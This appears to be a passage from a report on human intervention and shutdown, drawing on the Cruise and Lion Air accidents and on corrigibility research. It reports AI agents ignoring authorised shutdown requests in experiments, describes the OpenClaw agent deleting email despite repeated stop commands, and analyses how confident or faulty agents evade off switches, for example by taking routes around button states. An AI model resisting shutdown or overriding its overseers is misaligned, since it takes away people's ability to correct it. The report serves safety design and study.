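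Road-vehicle standards call a fallback state a "minimal risk condition." Koopman objects to the term because the state need not carry the lowest possible risk. SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and it excludes safety from its scope. Pulling over makes it less likely that another vehicle will hit the car, but it endangers anyone underneath. The Cruise software could not account for that danger because its model did not include anyone under the car. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be under it.

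Even so, a rule to wait could block traffic, which is a serious concern. On 2 October it would have kept the car in the lane for as long as staff took to connect and study the video. If the connection failed or the staff were busy, the car would have stayed there until somebody arrived. But the rule would apply only after a possible collision with a person, and the publicised strandings that Koopman mentions involved no injuries. He concludes that a brief wait is justified even if it adds to the disruption. That seems right for these crashes, because a wrong movement can injure someone badly, but it does not settle what a car should do after a minor scrape with another vehicle.

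Another fallback rule stopped the car from dragging the woman farther. Cruise ranked malfunctions on a five-level scale by how well the car could still drive, from faults that let it finish its shift to faults that made it brake quickly in its lane. As the woman's body resisted the car's motion, the left rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The difference accumulated until the software registered a fault and ordered a stop. Exponent describes this stop as immediate, but Koopman points out that it took three seconds, which matches a level at which the car slows gradually. Without the fault, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet.

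The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. Its malfunction scale could not make up for this because it ranked only the condition of the car, so it would not register a person underneath a car that was working perfectly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike Cruise's remote staff, who were far away and had almost no time, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 were in the cockpit and had several minutes. Their Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Five months later, a similar malfunction caused another MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to The Daily Herald's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

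Both accidents involved flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air.

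The official account of the Lion Air flight is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. At one point the flight recorder showed an angle of 18 degrees from the left sensor and −3 degrees from the right. MCAS was using the left sensor, which was faulty. In the software's model, the nose was too high, so pushing it down was the correct response.

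About five minutes after take-off, MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain used a switch to bring it back up. MCAS stopped and the stabiliser moved the other way, but about five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS started again. KNKT records 25 MCAS activations in the last six and a half minutes of the flight, roughly one every 15 seconds. The crew countered each of the first 21, but MCAS kept activating because moving the stabiliser did not change the faulty sensor reading that triggered it.

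The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The captain's nose-up commands had mostly lasted three to seven seconds, but the first officer's lasted one to four, too short to undo what the software was doing. In less than 50 seconds, the stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 (lower is more nose-down). The first officer pulled back on the control column with increasing force, from 65 to 93 pounds. By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

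The false angle also affected the pilots' information. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives notes that one falsely high reading can trigger the repeated nose-down commands, a stall warning on the affected side, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeeds or altitudes disagree. On Flight 610, the captain's control column shook for most of the flight to warn of a stall, and his instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. An automatic voice warned of low airspeed when the captain's display read 306 knots and the first officer's read 318. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the answer, 900 feet, lay between the cockpit readings of 790 and 1,040.

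The pilots knew something was wrong, and the first officer reported a flight control problem to air traffic control. But the alerts suggested a fault in the airspeed readings, so the captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had trouble finding it and was still working through it while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew had to identify the automatic trim as the cause before they could stop this permanently. The flight history lists no alert for it, and KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes MCAS as "undisclosed".

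The software was only part of the cause. Creedy reports that the investigators also found pilot errors and shortcomings in certification and maintenance. Still, the flight shows that having trained people at the controls does not guarantee a successful intervention. They need information accurate enough to find the fault, and their correction has to last.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and cannot command more movement than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The agreement check helps the software detect a wrong reading. If that check fails, the other two changes still prevent the software from repeatedly undoing the crew's corrections.

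### Where each intervention failed

The two accidents can now be matched to the four ways and to the steps of an intervention.

| How the model blocked intervention | Cruise car | Lion Air 610 | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, or no wait for an answer | Sent a request but moved before staff could respond | Gave no alert that identified the automatic trim | Signal |
| Outside signal misread or ignored | Treated the effect of a trapped person as a vehicle fault | Resumed nose-down trim after each correction by the crew | Notice (Cruise); act (Lion Air) |
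| Manoeuvre for the wrong situation | Pulled over as if after a side impact | Pushed the nose down as if it were too high | Reach a harmless state |
| Overseers given the same wrong picture | Sent clips that left out the drag | Showed the captain false readings and a false stall warning | Decide |

MCAS fits the third row only loosely, because it was a protective function that ran during normal flight, not a fallback for an aircraft that could not continue. What the fourth row describes also had different effects in the two cases. On Flight 610, the false readings misdirected the crew while they could still have saved the aircraft. In San Francisco, the drag was over before anyone could have acted on the clips, so what the clips left out delayed the company's response but did not prevent a rescue.

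The wrong manoeuvre did the most damage in the Cruise crash. Even with a perfect picture, the staff could not have responded in 0.05 seconds. The Lion Air crew had time for more than 20 corrections. Their main problems were that none of the corrections lasted and that the instruments drew attention to the airspeed. A faster communication link would not have helped in either case.

### What accident reports leave out

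Investigators examined these failures because people were killed or badly hurt. When a remote operator tells a car to stay where it is and the car obeys, there is seldom an investigation or a published report. The two accidents therefore show how a wrong model can block intervention, but not how often it does. The reports on the Cruise crash could be the same however many other injuries the company's staff had prevented that year.

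Harmless errors are also missing from the records. If the Cruise software had misjudged the location of the impact when nobody was under the car, the car might have pulled over safely, giving no one a reason to check. Without records of both successful interventions and harmless errors, nobody can calculate what share of failures a remote centre catches.

The Cruise evidence has further limits. Bryant Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its parent, General Motors, that some employees were unavailable for interview, and that the public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman, whose timeline depends on the same material, recommends assuming that Cruise's reports present the company as favourably as possible. Any such bias is less of a concern for the facts that matter most here, since Cruise had little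 to gain from reporting that its car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping.

The Lion Air aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, which landed safely. KNKT found that the defect entry after that flight was incomplete. The fault went unrepaired, and the aircraft took off the next morning as Flight 610.

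## When an agent with wrong beliefs ignores a shutdown order

On Lion Air Flight 610, the flight software MCAS pushed the nose down again after each of the crew's corrections. It followed a fixed rule and could not use those corrections as evidence about its sensor. A more capable agent could treat an order to stop as evidence that something is wrong, and stop for that reason. Since 2015, researchers have used small mathematical models to study when a rational agent would do this, when it would carry on, and what happens if its beliefs are wrong.

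### What a shutdown button requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described the problem for an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how well they serve a goal, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, and they list five requirements for one with a shutdown button:

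1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Designers could meet the first requirement by rewarding the agent for shutting down after a press, but a reward that is too small or too large gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. It can change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent by giving up 1 unit of utility from its normal goal. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the button alone gives 5 on average, while making a press less likely gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone gives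 15, while making a press more likely gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25.

One proposal, utility indifference, sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent would expect from carrying on. Soares and colleagues examined this and other partial solutions but knew of none that met all five requirements. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents that aim to be shut down and argues that they need not manipulate people into shutting them down.

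### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked instead whether an agent might accept shutdown because it is unsure that its action is a good one. In their model, a robot's objective is to maximise a human's utility. It is about to take an action with utility U for her, but it does not know U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which gives U.
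- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it is about to do and letting her decide. If she allows the action, the result is U, and if she switches the robot off, it is 0.

Suppose a farm robot is about to spray a field. Spraying is worth +10 to the farmer if the tank holds fertiliser and −100 if it holds weedkiller. The robot puts the probability of fertiliser at 0.99, and the farmer, who filled the tank, knows what is in it. Spraying at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If the robot defers, the farmer lets it spray fertiliser but stops it from spraying weedkiller, so deferring is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9. The difference of 1 is the expected loss that the farmer prevents.

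This holds for any beliefs about U, provided that the human always decides correctly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. Without her, the robot has to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of the average, which gives max(E[U], 0). The first quantity is never smaller:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

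The gain comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were certain that the tank held fertiliser, both sides would equal 10 and deferring would add nothing. Deferring also helps only if the human's decision depends on U. If the off switch triggered at random, it would stop good actions as often as bad ones, and deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the robot as uncertain about what the human wants. Mistaken systems are often wrong about facts instead, as when the Cruise software had the wrong location for the impact. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and they note in a footnote that a robot lacking a key fact may choose an action that the human knows to be disastrous. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) similarly distinguishes being sure of a goal from being sure of one's competence in pursuing it. An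 agent sure of its goal may still value oversight because people could correct its mistakes. Clark's argument that agents will treat oversight as a hindrance applies only to agents sure of both, and he notes that nobody has tested how common certainty about competence is.

### A human who sometimes errs

Now suppose the farmer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever chemical is in the tank. If p is the robot's probability that the tank holds fertiliser, deferring is worth

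10p(1 − e) − 100(1 − p)e,

and acting is worth 10p − 100(1 − p). Deferring is better only if

e < 100(1 − p) ÷ [10p + 100(1 − p)].

| Robot's probability of fertiliser | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the farmer never errs | Value of deferring if she errs 5% of the time | Error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.900 | 9.900 | 9.355 | 9.2% |
| 0.9999 | 9.989 | 9.999 | 9.499 | 0.1% |

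If the farmer errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot defers when it is 99 per cent sure the tank does not hold weedkiller, but sprays without asking when it is 99.99 per cent sure. If the tank actually holds weedkiller one time in a hundred, the more confident robot is wrong about the odds, and it doesn't ask because of that error.

The same limit applies to a robot that decides whether to obey an order to stop. At a confidence of 0.99, an order from this farmer raises the robot's probability of weedkiller from 1 to about 16 per cent. Spraying is then worth about −7.7, so the robot stops. At 0.9999, the order raises the probability only to about 0.2 per cent. Spraying is still worth about +9.8, so the robot ignores the order. Given its beliefs, it is right to conclude that the farmer has probably made a mistake.

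Stronger evidence could change the result. If three people who each err independently 5 per cent of the time all order the robot to stop, the probability it assigns to weedkiller rises to about 41 per cent and it stops, though orders from only two of them would not be enough.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for the robot's choice under any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The formula uses five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Confident agents bypass overseers mainly because of false alarms. Even if the farmer never misses weedkiller, a robot that puts the probability of fertiliser at 0.9999 defers only if she wrongly stops it less than about 0.1 per cent of the time when the tank holds fertiliser.

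Sometimes an agent is right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They also show that making an agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They therefore advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately. Systems often fail to do that, as the confidence scores and self-assessments described earlier show.

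### Carey's counterexample

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what happens when the agent's goal contains a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goal from that person's behaviour.

In Carey's example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human recommends an action, and the system decides whether to take it. The system's reward function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, is correct in 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent, the formula has a plus sign where the minus should be, so the system scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

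Both scores are higher than 1, so a faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In half of the cases where the system is faulty, or 5 per cent of all cases, the true result is −50, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases add at most 1.9. The expected value is at most −0.6 whatever the human does, so people would be better off not using the system.

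Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the system has started the risky action. Shutting down is worth 0, but a faulty system still expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order and the expected value stays negative. Further orders would not help. The system assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Under its faulty formula, shutting down is never best, so it can only conclude that the human picked the order at random.

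This is worse than the confident farm robot's error. The robot gave weedkiller a very low but nonzero probability, so three orders were enough to stop it. Carey's faulty system considers no possibility in which stopping is correct, so no number of orders to stop can give it a reason to obey.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, takes the most optimistic view of learned deference, arguing that an order to stop is credible evidence of danger, especially if people can show how serious their concern is. Thorstad, who is discussing catastrophes, holds that anyone who expects an agent to ignore emphatic warnings must explain why it would be so badly confused about human preferences, or so unconcerned with them. A sign error would be one explanation. Carey shows that learned deference can fail completely when such an error occurs, but he doesn't estimate how often that happens,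 and the 10 per cent is only an assumption for the example.

In the next version of the example, Carey hard-codes the system to shut down when the human orders it to, regardless of what it has calculated. The human can now recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. A working system takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts the risky action, shuts down and earns 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The faulty system still has the wrong goal and still doesn't detect that anything is wrong, but the human can prevent the loss.

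### Routes around the switch

Hard-coded obedience works only in states where the human can give the order, which Carey calls button states. If the system can reach the risky outcome without passing through one, a faulty system will do so, because it expects a large reward that a shutdown would prevent. The loss of 50 then occurs in 5 per cent of cases again, which makes the expected value negative. The hard-coding determines how the system responds to an order but does not affect how it plans beforehand.

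Designers might try to remove the incentive to avoid the switch by rewarding shutdown. Carey shows that a large reward makes working systems shut down as well, so they produce nothing. Under a simple version of utility indifference, the system gets the same reward for shutting down as for carrying on. It then avoids the button state if the detour yields even slightly more reward than the direct path. If the detour yields slightly less, the system passes through the button state and a person can stop it.

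A system can move out of reach of its stop command even if it has no tendency to resist shutdown. Suppose a drone's planning software rates being shut down and flying on as equally good. If flying through a valley with no radio reception saves a minute, the drone will take that route, and nobody can stop it while it is there. The designers could prevent this by making the software favor routes with reception.

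Another possible safeguard is to test the system's model before relying on it. Carey examines one such method, policy mixing, from *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli and colleagues (2017). The system obeys every order for a set number of steps while checking whether its model would have predicted those orders. If the predictions are accurate, it starts to act on its own judgement. Otherwise, it obeys permanently. Milli and colleagues also prove that departing from orders has an expected benefit of zero or more, provided the system's beliefs about the human's goal are correct.

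Policy mixing can detect a wrong model of what the human wants, but Carey describes an error it would miss. Suppose a system's software represents a good action and a harmful one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the system predicts this every time. Its accuracy appears perfect because the error cancels out, as it did with the biased speed sensor. Once the system starts to act on its own judgement, it carries out the harmful action. If the good action is shutting down, the system can pass the test and then ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

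### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Soares worked at the institute, and Russell was one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors.

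Suppose an AI system considers two goals equally likely to be the right one and believes that humans know which it is. If it pursued a compromise between them, it would score 4 as measured by the right goal. If it shuts down, the humans will pursue the right goal less efficiently than the system could, but still score 6. Shutting down is therefore better than compromising. But the system could avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself for a score of 9. Because the system can foresee this higher score, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

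Arbital considers preventing the system from learning which goal is right. This is difficult because the system defers to people in the belief that their behaviour depends on the right goal, and if so, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believed that their behaviour revealed nothing about the goal, it would have no reason to defer.

A system can learn the right goal only if its starting assumptions lead there once it has enough evidence. The argument that such a system needs no off switch, because it will do what people want, therefore depends on those assumptions. Arbital reports that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for them had quickly failed. If the assumptions are wrong, more evidence makes the system more confident without making it right. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose designers define its goal as people's internal satisfaction. It would try to learn whether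 opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would be expected to resist attempts to stop it drugging them.

Ordinary machines can lose their reason to defer in a similar way, even if they do no long-term planning. Suppose the farm robot starts with no information about what the tank holds and estimates the risk from its own record. By a standard rule of statistics, the probability that the next tank holds weedkiller is 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n tanks, all of fertiliser. After 98 tanks this is 1 per cent, and after 9,998 it is 0.01 per cent. A farmer who errs 5 per cent of the time could stop the robot after 98 tanks but not after 9,998. If a new supplier then delivers weedkiller in similar drums, the record no longer applies, but the robot's estimate does not change.

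### When the agent has information the human lacks

An agent with correct beliefs can also have good reason not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the model so that the human and the AI each observe only part of the situation. In its main example, an AI assistant is about to run a program that deletes files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the program is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the program; not running it is worth 0.

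| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing whether the program is legacy or modern. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The average over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best policy for both is therefore for the assistant to act without asking her half the time, even though it has the right goal and she is fully rational.

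Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. An agent that wrongly assumes it has all the human's information will therefore wrongly conclude that it never needs to defer. In the Cruise crash, remote staff may have seen a woman on the bonnet when the car's software had registered her position as beside the car.

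Giving the human more information can also make the AI ask less often. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems, and the human cannot distinguish version 1.0 from 1.1. The assistant does best by asking about both kinds of program. Once she can tell the versions apart, it does best by asking about only one kind, because she can then infer from the question which program it has. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, but there is less oversight.

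If the AI can pass on everything it observes, it can always defer without loss. This is a good reason to give operators full information instead of only a request for approval. Doing so helps less when the system is mistaken, because its report contains the same error as its internal model.

### Shutdown orders given to current AI agents

These models describe agents that calculate expected utilities. Today's AI agents run on language models, which designers train rather than program with an explicit formula for U. Experiments on these agents cannot confirm the theorems, but they show some of the same reasons for continuing after an order to stop.

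In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of tasks in progress and gave these records to seven current models in 63,000 tests. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that an authorised operator had sent the request. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' work. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. On those tasks, the most common reason the models gave for not complying was that the request looked suspicious. Most of the cases with this explanation came from Qwen, which seldom checked the signature.

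An agent's suspicion that an order is unauthorised has the same effect as a high human error rate in the off-switch game, because it makes the order weaker evidence that something is wrong. When Biyani and colleagues ran tests without signatures, Qwen's rate of ignoring requests on the command-line tasks was 47.5 per cent. Another model, Fable 5, had a rate of 23.0 per cent, compared with zero when requests were signed. They also hid unauthorised requests in files that the agents read, where the correct response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom ignored a real request, stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones, while Qwen stopped for none.

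Signatures do not prevent every refusal, since 60.8 per cent of the refusals on the developers' recordings came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents put the task first, some thought it was nearly finished, and a few misunderstood the order. After a warning that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop immediately, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. A separate AI model classified these stated reasons, and Biyani and colleagues point out that they do not establish why an agent acted as it did.

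Misunderstanding may also explain part of an earlier result. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models kept solving problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time after a shutdown warning. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Clarifying the order is a simple remedy, but it works only if the agent interprets the order correctly.

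### Learned deference or a hard override

A hard override makes an agent obey every order, including mistaken ones. The main argument for learned deference is that it lets the agent judge whether an order makes sense, for example by distinguishing an operator from a toddler, or a genuine request from text planted in a file.

Carey argues that a shutdown button should still work after every other safeguard has failed. Learned deference cannot guarantee this because it depends on the agent's starting beliefs, its reward function and how it classifies actions, any of which may be faulty. Carey proposes a small module that monitors for shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system, with code simple enough for engineers to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey considers this feasible within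 the CIRL framework.

Later work has tried to give agents the right incentives without relying on their uncertainty about the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an agent already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and neither prevents nor causes it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utility functions is enough for corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a game in which the human sends both the shutdown command and her preferences about the agent's actions. It requires the agent's preferences about shutdown to be independent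 of its preferences about other outcomes. An agent that met this requirement could badly misjudge the value of its task and still obey.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher and one of Biyani's co-authors, proposes agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run and only try to do well within whatever time they get. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, however valuable it thinks its work is. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues have trained agents close to this ideal to collect coins in simple grid worlds. Thorstad objects that even when pressing a button would give an agent time to collect many more coins, it presses the button only about half the time, so the loss has no upper limit.

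The case for an override is stronger when a system is mistaken rather than deceptive. Learned deference cannot be the only means of stopping a system whose beliefs may be wrong, because it is weakest when the agent is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to stop it. An override still works then, as long as it can reach the agent. Learned deference remains useful for deciding when to ask for help, since an override cannot act until someone gives an order.

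### Assumptions that fail in practice

The off-switch game assumes that the agent makes only one decision and loses nothing by waiting. Garber and colleagues note that earlier research found its main results hold only if getting human feedback has no downside. A car in traffic cannot wait without risk, and an office that supervises hundreds of agents has a limited number of people to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore studies when to use limited human attention, without requiring the agent to be uncertain about the human's preferences.

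The game also lets the robot defer every time it acts. MCAS had no such option, because no part of its program checked whether the pilots might know better. A system can defer only where its designers have provided for it or its training has taught it to.

When a system cannot recognise its own failures, the most doubtful assumption is that the human's errors are independent of the machine's. In the formula from Wängberg and colleagues, safety depends on how reliable the human is when the action is harmful. An operator who catches 95 per cent of harmful actions in tests may catch far fewer when she relies on the system's own reports. If the faulty sensor that misled the farm robot also makes its display show "fertiliser", the farmer will approve the weedkiller, and the robot's deference to her will not prevent the harm.

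## Stop commands and kill switches

A built-in override can stop an agent that has calculated it should continue, but only if someone gives the order and it reaches a part of the system that will carry it out. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment, gave three stop commands to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that was running on a computer in her home and connected to her email, but they had no effect.

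Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. Yue had told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to fit the language model's limited working space. By her account, this removed her instruction, leaving the agent with the task of clearing out old email but not the requirement to ask first.

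The agent posted its commands to a chat that Yue could read on her phone, so she noticed quickly. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands. She then ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes a screenshot in which she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

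By 6:01, Yue had completed the first four of the six steps of an intervention, from noticing the failure to sending the command. The fifth step failed because she could only ask the agent to stop from her phone, not force it to.

### Cooperative and forced stops

Yue's messages were a cooperative stop, which requires the system to receive the order, interpret it and end its own work. Killing the processes was a forced stop, which removes something the system needs to act. A forced stop works regardless of what the system's internal model contains, but every version of it leaves something running.

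| What the stop removes | What the system can no longer do | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a message to the agent) | Nothing, unless the agent obeys | Everything |
| The running process | Choose further actions | Sub-agents, and commands already sent to other computers |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Use the accounts they open | Local work, and work in accounts with other credentials |
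| Network access | Reach other computers | Local work, and jobs already running elsewhere |
| Power | Anything on that machine | Jobs on other machines |

If Yue had been able to revoke the agent's access to her mailbox from her phone, she could have stopped the deletions without running to the computer.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges that the agent cannot tamper with. OpenClaw's developers took a step in that direction within days of Yue's post by adding phrases that trigger a stop, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which she had sent (OpenClaw, 2026). Software can match a fixed phrase without relying on a language model to interpret it. The phrase must be the whole message, so a request such as "stop the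 newsletters" doesn't shut down the agent. But people in a hurry don't always use the listed words, and the release notes don't list Yue's 6:02 message.

Testing a cooperative stop requires a strict definition of success, because an agent can acknowledge an order to stop and still finish what it was doing. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent receives a halt order after its first or second command, either as a message in the conversation or as text in the command's output. The agent counts as having stopped only if it issues no further commands.

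### Human and automatic triggers

Both kinds of stop need a trigger. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid writes that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill, and that their knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system. Yue had this independent knowledge because she remembered what she had told the agent, so she did not have to ask it whether the deletions were correct.

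Where people are too slow, designers can use what McDermid calls an automated off switch. Computerised stock markets use one to suspend trading in a share if its value leaves a set range. A similar trigger for an email agent might kill its process after 20 deletions in a minute. If the agent deletes five messages a second, the trigger fires after four seconds, even if nobody is watching and whatever the reason for the deletions. The trigger should count deletions at the mail server, not from the agent's own reports.

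The same trigger would also stop an agent whose user wanted 5,000 old newsletters deleted. She would have to raise the limit or turn off the trigger for that job, which would leave her with less protection if the agent started deleting the wrong messages.

### The time budget

A stop prevents harm only if all six steps finish first. For a vehicle, the time taken translates into distance. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

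d = vt + v² ÷ 2a.

Take a car travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. Someone needs 3.3 seconds to notice a problem, decide to stop the car and transmit the command, and the car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The distance is

d = 25 × 3.3 + 25² ÷ 12 = 82.5 + 52.1 ≈ 135 metres.

The car covers most of that distance before it starts to brake. If an obstacle is 100 metres away, the car will hit it at about 20 metres per second. To stop in time, the person would have to notice the problem, decide to act and send the stop command within 1.9 seconds. Better brakes could hardly make up for the delay, because after 3.3 seconds the car has only 17.5 metres left. To stop in that distance, it would have to brake at about 18 metres per second squared, which is three times as hard and far beyond what an ordinary car can do.

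A program can stop choosing actions as soon as its process ends, but an agent that takes 5 actions a second completes 300 if the stop is delayed by a minute. Yue's messages span about three minutes, which would allow 900 actions at that rate. The number of actions can also understate the damage, because a single command can delete a whole database. One comment in her agent's commands described a loop that would run until all the old email was gone. If the first wrong action is irreversible, the time available is a fraction of a second, which is too short for a person to trigger a stop.

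### Permissions that lapse

A system that relies on a stop command will keep running if the connection is down or the operator has fallen ill. Designers can reverse this default by giving the system permission to operate for a limited time, so that it stops unless someone or something renews the permission. Railways have long used a version called the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

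For a software agent, a server could grant access to a mailbox for 60 seconds at a time and renew it as long as the operator's console stays connected. If the renewals stop at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for another 30 seconds on average and 60 at most, enough for 150 and 300 actions at 5 actions a second. Granting access for 10 seconds at a time reduces these figures to 25 and 50 actions, but then any outage longer than 10 seconds also stops a healthy agent.

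*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends checking an agent's authority at every privileged action, not just at the start of a task. The paper proposes this mainly to prevent agents from delegating tasks that they have no authority to perform themselves. With these checks, withdrawing a permission also takes effect at the agent's next privileged action. The drawback is that every such action then depends on the checking service.

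A permission that expires unless renewed solves the problem of a lost connection, such as when a drone is in a valley without radio reception, but it doesn't necessarily help with an unrecognised failure. If the server renews access whenever the console is connected, an agent that deletes the wrong email over a good connection will keep its access. If a person has to renew it, they will refuse only if they have noticed the deletions.

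A fixed lifespan without renewal stops an agent even when nobody has noticed a failure. An agent that takes 5 actions a second and shuts down after an hour can take at most 18,000 actions. That could still empty an inbox, but without the limit, an unnoticed failure could continue for months.

### When stopping does harm

Some systems cannot always stop safely. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land. A car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. A program that stops halfway through a data migration may leave some customer records in the old database and others in the new one, so a website that reads from only one database shows incomplete accounts.

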